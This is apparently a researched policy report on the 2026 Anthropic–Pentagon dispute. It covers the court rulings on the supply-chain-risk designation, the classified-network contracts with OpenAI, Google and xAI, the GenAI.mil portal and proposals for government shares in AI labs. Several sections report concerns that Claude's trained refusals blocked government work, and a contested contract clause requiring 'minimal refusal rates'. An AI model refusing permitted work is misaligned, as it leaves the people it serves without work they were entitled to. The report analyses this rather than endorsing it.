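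Much of Lin's reasoning rests on how officials behaved, which she thought was inconsistent with a sincere fear of sabotage. They had threatened to commandeer Claude days before calling it a danger, and they were still negotiating for it the day after. In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and news reports indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

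The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused the term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this partly because of timing: the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the newspapers. The timing is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Hegseth had made the term mandatory in January and Anthropic's refusal became final in February, which could also explain why the talk began then.

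Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and increased further because the company was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Giving interviews does not make software more likely to fail, though it might, as the government argued, make a customer trust a supplier less. But if the government may exclude any company it trusts less because of that company's public criticism, it can exclude nearly any critic.

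Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI vendor, and she did not rule on that choice. If the Pentagon had simply cancelled Anthropic's agreement and bought from OpenAI, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case. It might not have sued, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

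The main question was what Congress meant by a supply chain risk in the 2018 law. The law defines this as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add malicious functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress had spies and saboteurs in mind. Katsas considered each verb separately and concluded that not all of them require a bad motive, since "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic's actions mattered regardless of its motives. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in the case.

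On that reading, the facts favoured the Pentagon. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same events. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company had no objection to that use. The two judges mostly asked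 different questions. Lin asked whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything, and Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had grounds to worry that Claude might not follow instructions. He also deferred more to the Pentagon because the subject was national security.

They disagreed more directly about free speech. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his timeline at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic finally refused the term. Katsas thought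 Hegseth's language about "virtue-signaling" was a regrettable basis for judging official action, but that Hegseth's post was plainly about the contract.

Katsas gives the better explanation of why the relationship ended. Officials who wanted to silence Anthropic would hardly have spent the first days of March trying to sign a contract with it. Lin is more convincing about why it ended with a presidential denunciation and a ban on unrelated private business, since a dispute over a contract term doesn't call for either. Both judges could be right to some extent, because Lin was considering the boycott and Trump's order, while Katsas had to decide only whether the exclusion under the 2018 law was legal.

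Anthropic also complained that it had no chance to respond in advance. The 2018 law normally requires advance notice, but an agency head can postpone it for an urgent national-security interest. Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to object. The urgency is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep using Claude for another six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its first motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

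Henderson dissented over the definition. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. In her dissent, she concluded that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Anthropic had not done so, as its restrictions were written into its contracts. Because she found that the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to address the First Amendment.

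Her reading seems more natural. A list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions suggests that the general word at the end covers similar things. If "deny" includes openly declining to allow a use, many ordinary software licences, such as one that caps the number of users, begin to resemble national-security threats. Frazier (2026) makes a related argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He thinks the record of Congress's debates describes different dangers from those the majority inferred from dictionary definitions. Katsas's side can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law refers to an adversary, and that this was probably deliberate.

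### What the government may now do to a supplier

An agency head who follows the steps in the 2018 law can now exclude a technology supplier for keeping a limit that the agency considers unacceptable, and stop contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The agency must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary, but it does not have to show that the supplier is hostile, dishonest or foreign. Henderson wrote that a contractor becomes a risk under this rule simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over these cases, so no other appeals court can adopt a narrower reading.

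The power is limited to information technology and national security, and the ruling did not revive Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. But a contractor that uses Claude in its offices still has to make sure that none of it ends up in Pentagon work, and it may decide that dropping Claude entirely is simpler. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing that.

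On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold pending the D.C. ruling. The parties had not settled the Washington case by November, and for now the Pentagon can lawfully keep Claude out of its systems.

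### The best case for each side

The Pentagon can defend its position even though Anthropic can't reach into a deployed model to shut it off. If a military builds its planning, intelligence and logistics around one company's model, as the Pentagon had begun to do with Claude on its classified networks, that company can still sue over a breach of contract or decline to supply an upgrade. It also decides how to train the next model, and Anthropic has said that it will train its models to follow the company's own principles. Even a small doubt about whether the model will refuse a task is a serious problem in wartime, because commanders would have to plan around a possible refusal and might discover it only when they needed the model.

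*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a moderate version of the argument. Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that a claim of national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters also cannot remove Amodei, whereas they can remove a president who misuses the armed forces.

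This is a good argument for not buying Claude. It also supports keeping Claude out of contractors' military products, because the Pentagon had mostly used it through other companies' platforms, where it would have remained after the direct agreement ended. It does much less to justify the other measures. Concerns about reliability in battle did not require the Treasury or the housing regulator to stop using Claude. The contract term would not have solved the problem that struck Katsas, since a model trained to refuse a task may refuse it regardless of what its maker has agreed to.

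Anthropic's strongest argument is that sellers can decide what to sell. A company that offers a product on stated terms has deceived nobody, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. If he did, the refusal caused him some inconvenience, which Anthropic had offered to help with. Punishing a company for the terms it offers also affects others. Lin observed that a public example works by deterrence, and that the likely audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. Those companies know things about their models that the government needs to hear, including which tasks the models are not ready for, and they may keep quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

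This argument is weakest where the customer cannot easily leave. In February 2026, Claude was doing sensitive work that the Pentagon had not yet arranged for other labs to take over, and a war was starting. A supplier in that position has power over the customer, so "take it or leave it" isn't a neutral offer. But the Pentagon had made itself dependent on Claude, as Michael later admitted. The ordinary remedy is to find more suppliers. The harsher measures make more sense as a way to keep the new suppliers from asking for the same exceptions.

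### What the other labs did

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. In an internal message that The Information published in early March, and that Lin quoted, Amodei dismissed the protections OpenAI said it had obtained as "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. Google and xAI also reached classified agreements that year, helping to fill the gap left by Anthropic's designation.

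Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March and again in April. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI among the people who understand it best. Their employers competed directly with Anthropic and had just gained from its exclusion.

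TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, CCIA and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, and ACT, which represents app developers, filed separately. The Chamber of Progress joined a brief with civil-liberties groups. The associations said in the San Francisco case that their members had faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, with no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. They feared that the government could treat any of their members the same way, without findings or a hearing. Smaller companies and investors, including the AI-detection firm Pangram and the Omidyar Network, also backed Anthropic.

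Anthropic's other supporters in Washington included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians, according to briefs listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the company during the case and again when it asked for a rehearing.

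The same docket contains no brief from OpenAI, Google or xAI as companies, although engineers at Anthropic's rivals signed in its support. The companies had conflicting interests. A rule that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier over its contract terms could hurt any of them later, but for now it had removed their strongest competitor from classified work. Staying out of the case while trade groups objected let them serve both interests without antagonizing the Pentagon. Their silence does not show that they approved of the exclusion, since a company with pending contracts has reason to avoid siding with the Pentagon's opponent in court.

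### What exclusion cost

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, many of them afraid of being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

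Anthropic made these forecasts while asking for emergency help, so it had a strong incentive to make them large. They also assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but after 27 days Lin suspended the two that threatened the most revenue, Trump's order and the ban on unrelated business. Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them.

Anthropic's direct loss from the exclusion is fairly small. It lost the chance to earn at most another $198 million under its prototype agreement, or about 1% of a year's revenue at its reported March rate of $19 billion. Work through contractors such as Palantir was probably worth more, but neither side has published a figure. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about 16% of that revenue and would have required many ordinary companies to abandon Claude to protect their military business. On this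 evidence, the exclusion has more likely cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars than billions, though these figures would not include business lost from a large contractor that quietly chose another model.

The government cited press reports from April and June to show that Anthropic's revenue was still growing after the designation and that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting Anthropic by then. She was right about the measures she had suspended, but the D.C. Circuit had left the other designation in force all spring, so the growth suggests that a fast-growing lab can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. We still don't know whether it could survive the boycott Hegseth announced, because a court stopped the boycott within a month.

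## The agreements for classified networks in 2026

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, which the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work and for planning operations. By 1 May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies to supply those systems. It said all eight covered "lawful operational use", which is close to the term Anthropic had refused. The details differ by company. OpenAI has published enough of its contract for outsiders to check whether its restrictions go beyond what the law already requires.

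### From one supplier to eight

xAI signed first. On 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, a defence official confirmed that xAI would let the military use Grok in classified systems. The company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. The military had used it, through Palantir, in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and nobody knew whether Grok could do the same work.

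The Pentagon was also hurrying its talks with Google and OpenAI, and officials insisted that both would have to accept the same standard. One of Axios' sources said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", but the company reached one four days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the agreement as "definitely rushed".

OpenAI said it had signed partly to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Signing within hours of Hegseth's announcement weakened Anthropic's position in any settlement by making it easier to replace, though OpenAI's requests may well have been sincere.

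Google signed its agreement at 4 p.m. on 27 April by amending its existing Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That same day, more than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse. A staff letter in 2018 had helped to end Google's part in Project Maven, but the 2026 letter did not stop the deal.

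The Pentagon's announcement on 1 May first listed seven companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it would pay for them.

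Only three of the eight suppliers, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had a well-known frontier model of their own that could replace Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing infrastructure, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection, which Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model by July.

Emil Michael said the Pentagon had deliberately mixed proprietary models, infrastructure companies and open-source models, and that using open-source models was a new effort for the department. Open models have an obvious appeal for the department, which had just fallen out with Anthropic. In its announcement, the War Department also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", presumably in contrast to Anthropic.

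### OpenAI's clauses and the law

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines for the company's technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract wording in the same post begins by letting the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", so the red lines add contractual limits mainly where a clause forbids something the law allows.

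The weapons clause in OpenAI's agreement does not seem to add any limit beyond existing law and policy. The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing if no rule requires human control. Warren (2026) pointed out in her July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate, and it can rewrite the directive. The clause does let OpenAI claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon violates its own policy.

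The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules. If no rule requires a person to approve a ranking of suspects, for example, the clause would let the model produce one unsupervised.

A third clause repeats the directive's requirement for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone uses AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. OpenAI may have gained some protection here, because the clause cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen its terms. That is plausible for the testing requirement, because if Hegseth weakened the directive, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 rule still applied to its models. It is less plausible for the weapons clause,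 which gives no date and refers to whatever policy "requires".

The original surveillance clauses mostly listed laws that already bound the Pentagon, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it could still allow extensive monitoring under some constraints. Another ruled out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

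None of this covered data that the government buys. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy information about Americans from data brokers, and that using AI to analyse huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance. Asked on X whether the contract would allow this, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to do it. The Intercept (2026) called that false and cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report. Warren likewise wrote in her letter that the Pentagon regularly acquires such datasets.

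On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal information bought commercially. These terms restrict the Pentagon more than the law does, since buying such information is legal.

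The new wording has weaknesses. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out information about Americans that the military collects while monitoring someone else. The first sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. That argument seems weak, because the second sentence would then add almost nothing. A more basic problem was that the two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revision on 3 March (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement excludes mass domestic surveillance, but it has not released the full text.

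Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No law required that promise, which keeps the model away from the agency best equipped for large-scale spying. OpenAI and the Pentagon can end it by agreement, and the public might not find out if they do.

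The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake" and want favourable publicity, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. The second possibility fits the weapons clause fairly well. OpenAI can read the clause as a ban on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can read it as a restatement of its own policy, so both could sign it in a hurry without resolving the difference.

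### Safeguards outside the clauses

Besides contract language, OpenAI relies on safeguards that may limit the military more than the clauses do. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. It runs its own "safety stack", software around the model that includes classifiers to check for prohibited uses. It also keeps security-cleared staff involved.

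OpenAI supplies the model through the cloud, so a drone can't run ChatGPT on board under this agreement. OpenAI says this also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. That is probably true of weapons that must work without a connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send it to a weapon over a data link, so this safeguard doesn't cover every case.

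OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which would let the company block a lawful request that no published clause forbids. If it did so, it would be in much the same position as Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit later counted the trained refusals of Anthropic's model among the reasons for excluding Anthropic. The Pentagon has presumably accepted OpenAI's discretion because it does not expect the company to use it often.

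OpenAI's claim that all this gives it better guarantees than Anthropic had has some merit. Anthropic's contract banned two uses even if the law allowed them, but the company could not see what users did with Claude after delivering it. The Pentagon made weaker promises to OpenAI, but OpenAI says it has a better chance of noticing a violation. That helps only if OpenAI acts on what it sees. The remedy it mentions is terminating the contract, which would be hard for a company that hopes for more government work.

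Under the amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, OpenAI places cleared engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. OpenAI describes its engineers as a safeguard, and because they are on site they may be the first to notice misuse. But their job under this clause is to make the system work for the unit they are with, and after some months many of them will probably see things much as the unit does.

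The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which officials blacked out completely. It could cover OpenAI's right to monitor how the military uses its models, the military's own supervision of the system, or something else. The released papers on xAI and Google contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that their terms differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' classified-network agreements.

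OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon plans a working group, which OpenAI will join, to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. It would include leaders from the frontier labs, cloud companies and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. Competitors would discuss military AI together with the Pentagon, rather than each lab briefing it separately as under the 2025 provisions.

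### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Another document from the same lawsuit, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, caused more trouble. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's tasks, and defines these as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

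OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the document with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer handling the case first said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not final and the right version would follow at some point.

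In between, Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but then stopped replying.

OpenAI's denial is probably true. It is specific and covers every version of the contract, and lying about a document that the government may soon have to release would be a foolish risk. The signed paper of 6 February is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't refute the denial, since the company could have signed a version of P00003 from which the Pentagon had already removed the phrase. Bliss's denial is narrower, because a contract that a later version replaced might not count as "active". Outsiders can't settle this yet, because the version of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models but all the text beneath it is blacked out.

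Even OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for the clause, and it is easy to see why. An ordinary chatbot refuses many requests that are routine for a military. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, and a staff officer with a lawful order would find that useless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the phrase probably meant a model with few safeguards or none, but it could also mean a model that refuses only when it has a good reason. The word "minimal" is a problem because it doesn't specify which refusals should remain, and any lab that met such a target would be under pressure to reduce refusals further.

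### What Google and xAI accepted

Google's contract is not public, but The Information reported parts of it. It allows "any lawful government purpose". Another sentence says the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which it takes to include choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

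This wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions target selection and applies whether or not another rule requires human control. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* calls it advisory. The sentence is also ambiguous, because "without appropriate human oversight" could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, mass surveillance is acceptable if it has appropriate human oversight.

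Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its own. This is the biggest known difference between the two deals, and the reason Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's more permissive. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The employees' letter had argued that Google could guarantee it would not be associated with harmful uses only by rejecting classified work altogether.

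The least is known about xAI, whose deal seems to have no publicly known limits beyond the law.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | By 23 February | 27 February | 27 April |
| Permitted use | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | Nothing published | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance |
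| Autonomous weapons | Nothing published | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight |
| Safety settings | Nothing published | OpenAI says it decides | Google adjusts them on request |
| Best public evidence | Press reports | Extracts that OpenAI published | Press reports |

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms as OpenAI, but two months later Google accepted looser ones. Google may have bargained less hard or cared less about the terms. The Pentagon may also have had less need to make concessions to a third lab after signing two.

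On 11 February, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for steering drone swarms by voice, although it had been doing well. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon did not punish Google, and signed the classified deal with it ten weeks later. A lab can apparently decline a weapons project without much trouble, but the Pentagon treated it as a much more serious matter when Anthropic tried to limit what the military did with a product it was already using.

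Google is also investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, the lab that refused the Pentagon's term, so it will profit if Anthropic does well. Google said in its statement on the April deal that it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI labs and technology companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The companies signed separately and, as far as anyone knows, did not form a consortium.

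### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic tools that US forces were using in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

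On 10 September, a little after the deadline, Michael told reporters that the transition on classified systems was about 90% complete. Vincent reported that work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military data platform through which much of the armed forces used Claude, had moved "months ago", and that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. On the same occasion, Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September, which Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for the president and the Pentagon. By then, the ruling had little effect on which models the military would use that autumn.

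The move seems to have finished at about that time. A South Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), relayed a BBC story of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. According to the report, removing Claude took longer than planned because so many systems contained it. This account is second-hand, and the Pentagon may have made exceptions. The report does not mention the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

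If the report is right, the Pentagon took about seven months, during a war, to replace a model that its own officials had thought would be very hard to replace. The change must have caused some disruption, and some staff presumably lost tools they liked. Michael said the transition had "been great", but he was the official who had negotiated with Anthropic and failed to reach a deal. Still, other labs have reason to doubt their own bargaining power. Being the only supplier gave Anthropic some protection for a few months, and each new agreement shortened the time that the next lab could count on such protection.

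### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff use these models through GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, rather than on the classified networks. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than 3 million potential users among service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude off the portal, and ChatGPT and Grok were added only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). For almost nine months, while Michael was criticising reliance on one supplier in the classified systems, the Pentagon's main unclassified portal offered only one lab's models.

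The new versions are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI's version, which the Pentagon calls ChatGPT Mil, is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It launched with chat, file handling, projects and custom chatbots for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms, and the Pentagon promised more features. Grok is called Starshield AI, after SpaceX's line of government products.

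By 1 May, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, and the War Department said they had produced "tens of millions of prompts" and "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Even 90 million prompts would average only about 70 per user, or three a week, so many people must have tried the portal a few times and then stopped. The announcement also said the tools were cutting many tasks from months to days, but it gave no examples.

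Some of the use may not be voluntary, either. One official told Vincent that staff who had not run their work through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official reasonably wanted staff to learn a new skill, but such a requirement makes usage a poor measure of how useful the tools are.

A second official thought the Pentagon should avoid overselling its progress. This person pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil has no API, so other software can't call its models, and it can't work inside an email inbox. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although the Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of them and in July trained sailors to build them. Perhaps the portal's agents can't do what this official wants, or not everyone has access to them.

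These complaints come from only two anonymous officials and may not be representative. They are mostly about how the Pentagon has connected the models to its systems. Adding ChatGPT and Grok does little to fix that, because even a better model can't answer an email without access to the inbox.

### Warren's questions

On 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth ten sets of questions about the May agreements and asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. She had already written to him in March. Her main request was the full contract language with all eight companies, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations.

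Warren asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies and, if not, why. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If OpenAI received a restriction on buying Americans' data that Anthropic could not get, it would be harder to believe that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over the substance of its terms. If Anthropic turned down the same offer, it would look more stubborn than it has claimed to be.

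Warren also asked why the Pentagon had picked Reflection when the company had not yet released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. Her letter presents no evidence that any official had. The Pentagon may have chosen Reflection because it wanted an American supplier of open models, but outsiders cannot check this without published selection criteria.

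Her other questions are about how the military uses AI. She asked whether it relies on AI at any stage of choosing targets and how it verifies the results, whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, and whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance, meaning the collection of people's information while monitoring someone else. She also asked what tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different labs' models. This comparison should be fairly easy now that three labs' models are on the same portal.

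Congress could also settle some of this by law. In April, advocacy groups hoped to add rules on military AI to the annual defence bill, Axios reported. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a person with less time than that to review a strike would approve it without real scrutiny. Five seconds is still very little time for a decision to kill someone, but such a rule would apply to every supplier, however hard each had bargained.

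The public record partly answers a few of Warren's questions. The terms are not identical, if the reports about Google's safety settings are right. OpenAI's contract appears to have changed after 28 February, since both sides said they were changing it. Its current terms should become clearer if the government produces the "correct document" that its lawyer promised The Intercept.

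## Proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies

The Pentagon's contracts make the government a customer of the labs. In June 2026, journalists reported that it might also become a part-owner, and in July they reported that OpenAI had suggested giving it 5% of the company. By early December, no lab had announced a deal to give or sell shares to the government, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had published draft terms. But the administration has signed ownership deals with other companies, and those with Intel and US Steel show how much the terms matter.

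### Who proposed what

The idea that AI companies would voluntarily give the government shares came from OpenAI. The government would spend the returns on the public, perhaps by paying every household a dividend. Sam Altman pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before 4 June 2026, when NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* first reported it. OpenAI had published a version of the idea in April, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI. Its paper did not specify where the fund's money would come from.

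Trump confirmed the talks the next day, describing a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He also said that he had spoken to all of the companies and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it (Fortune, 2026). A source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, but Trump could still have spoken to the company about something vaguer than equity.

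Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a much more drastic plan on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, which they would pay in shares, according to Fortune (2026). The government would also get seats on their boards. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Paying about 340 million people that amount would take roughly 5% of the fund every year. Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, but their goals seem to differ, because Sanders wants the public to be able to stop what the companies do as well as profit from it.

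Trump's advisers disagreed about where donated shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the 2025 tax law created, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor. The choice affects control as well as who gets the money, because officials running a fund would hold a large block of votes, while the government would have much less say over shares spread across millions of accounts.

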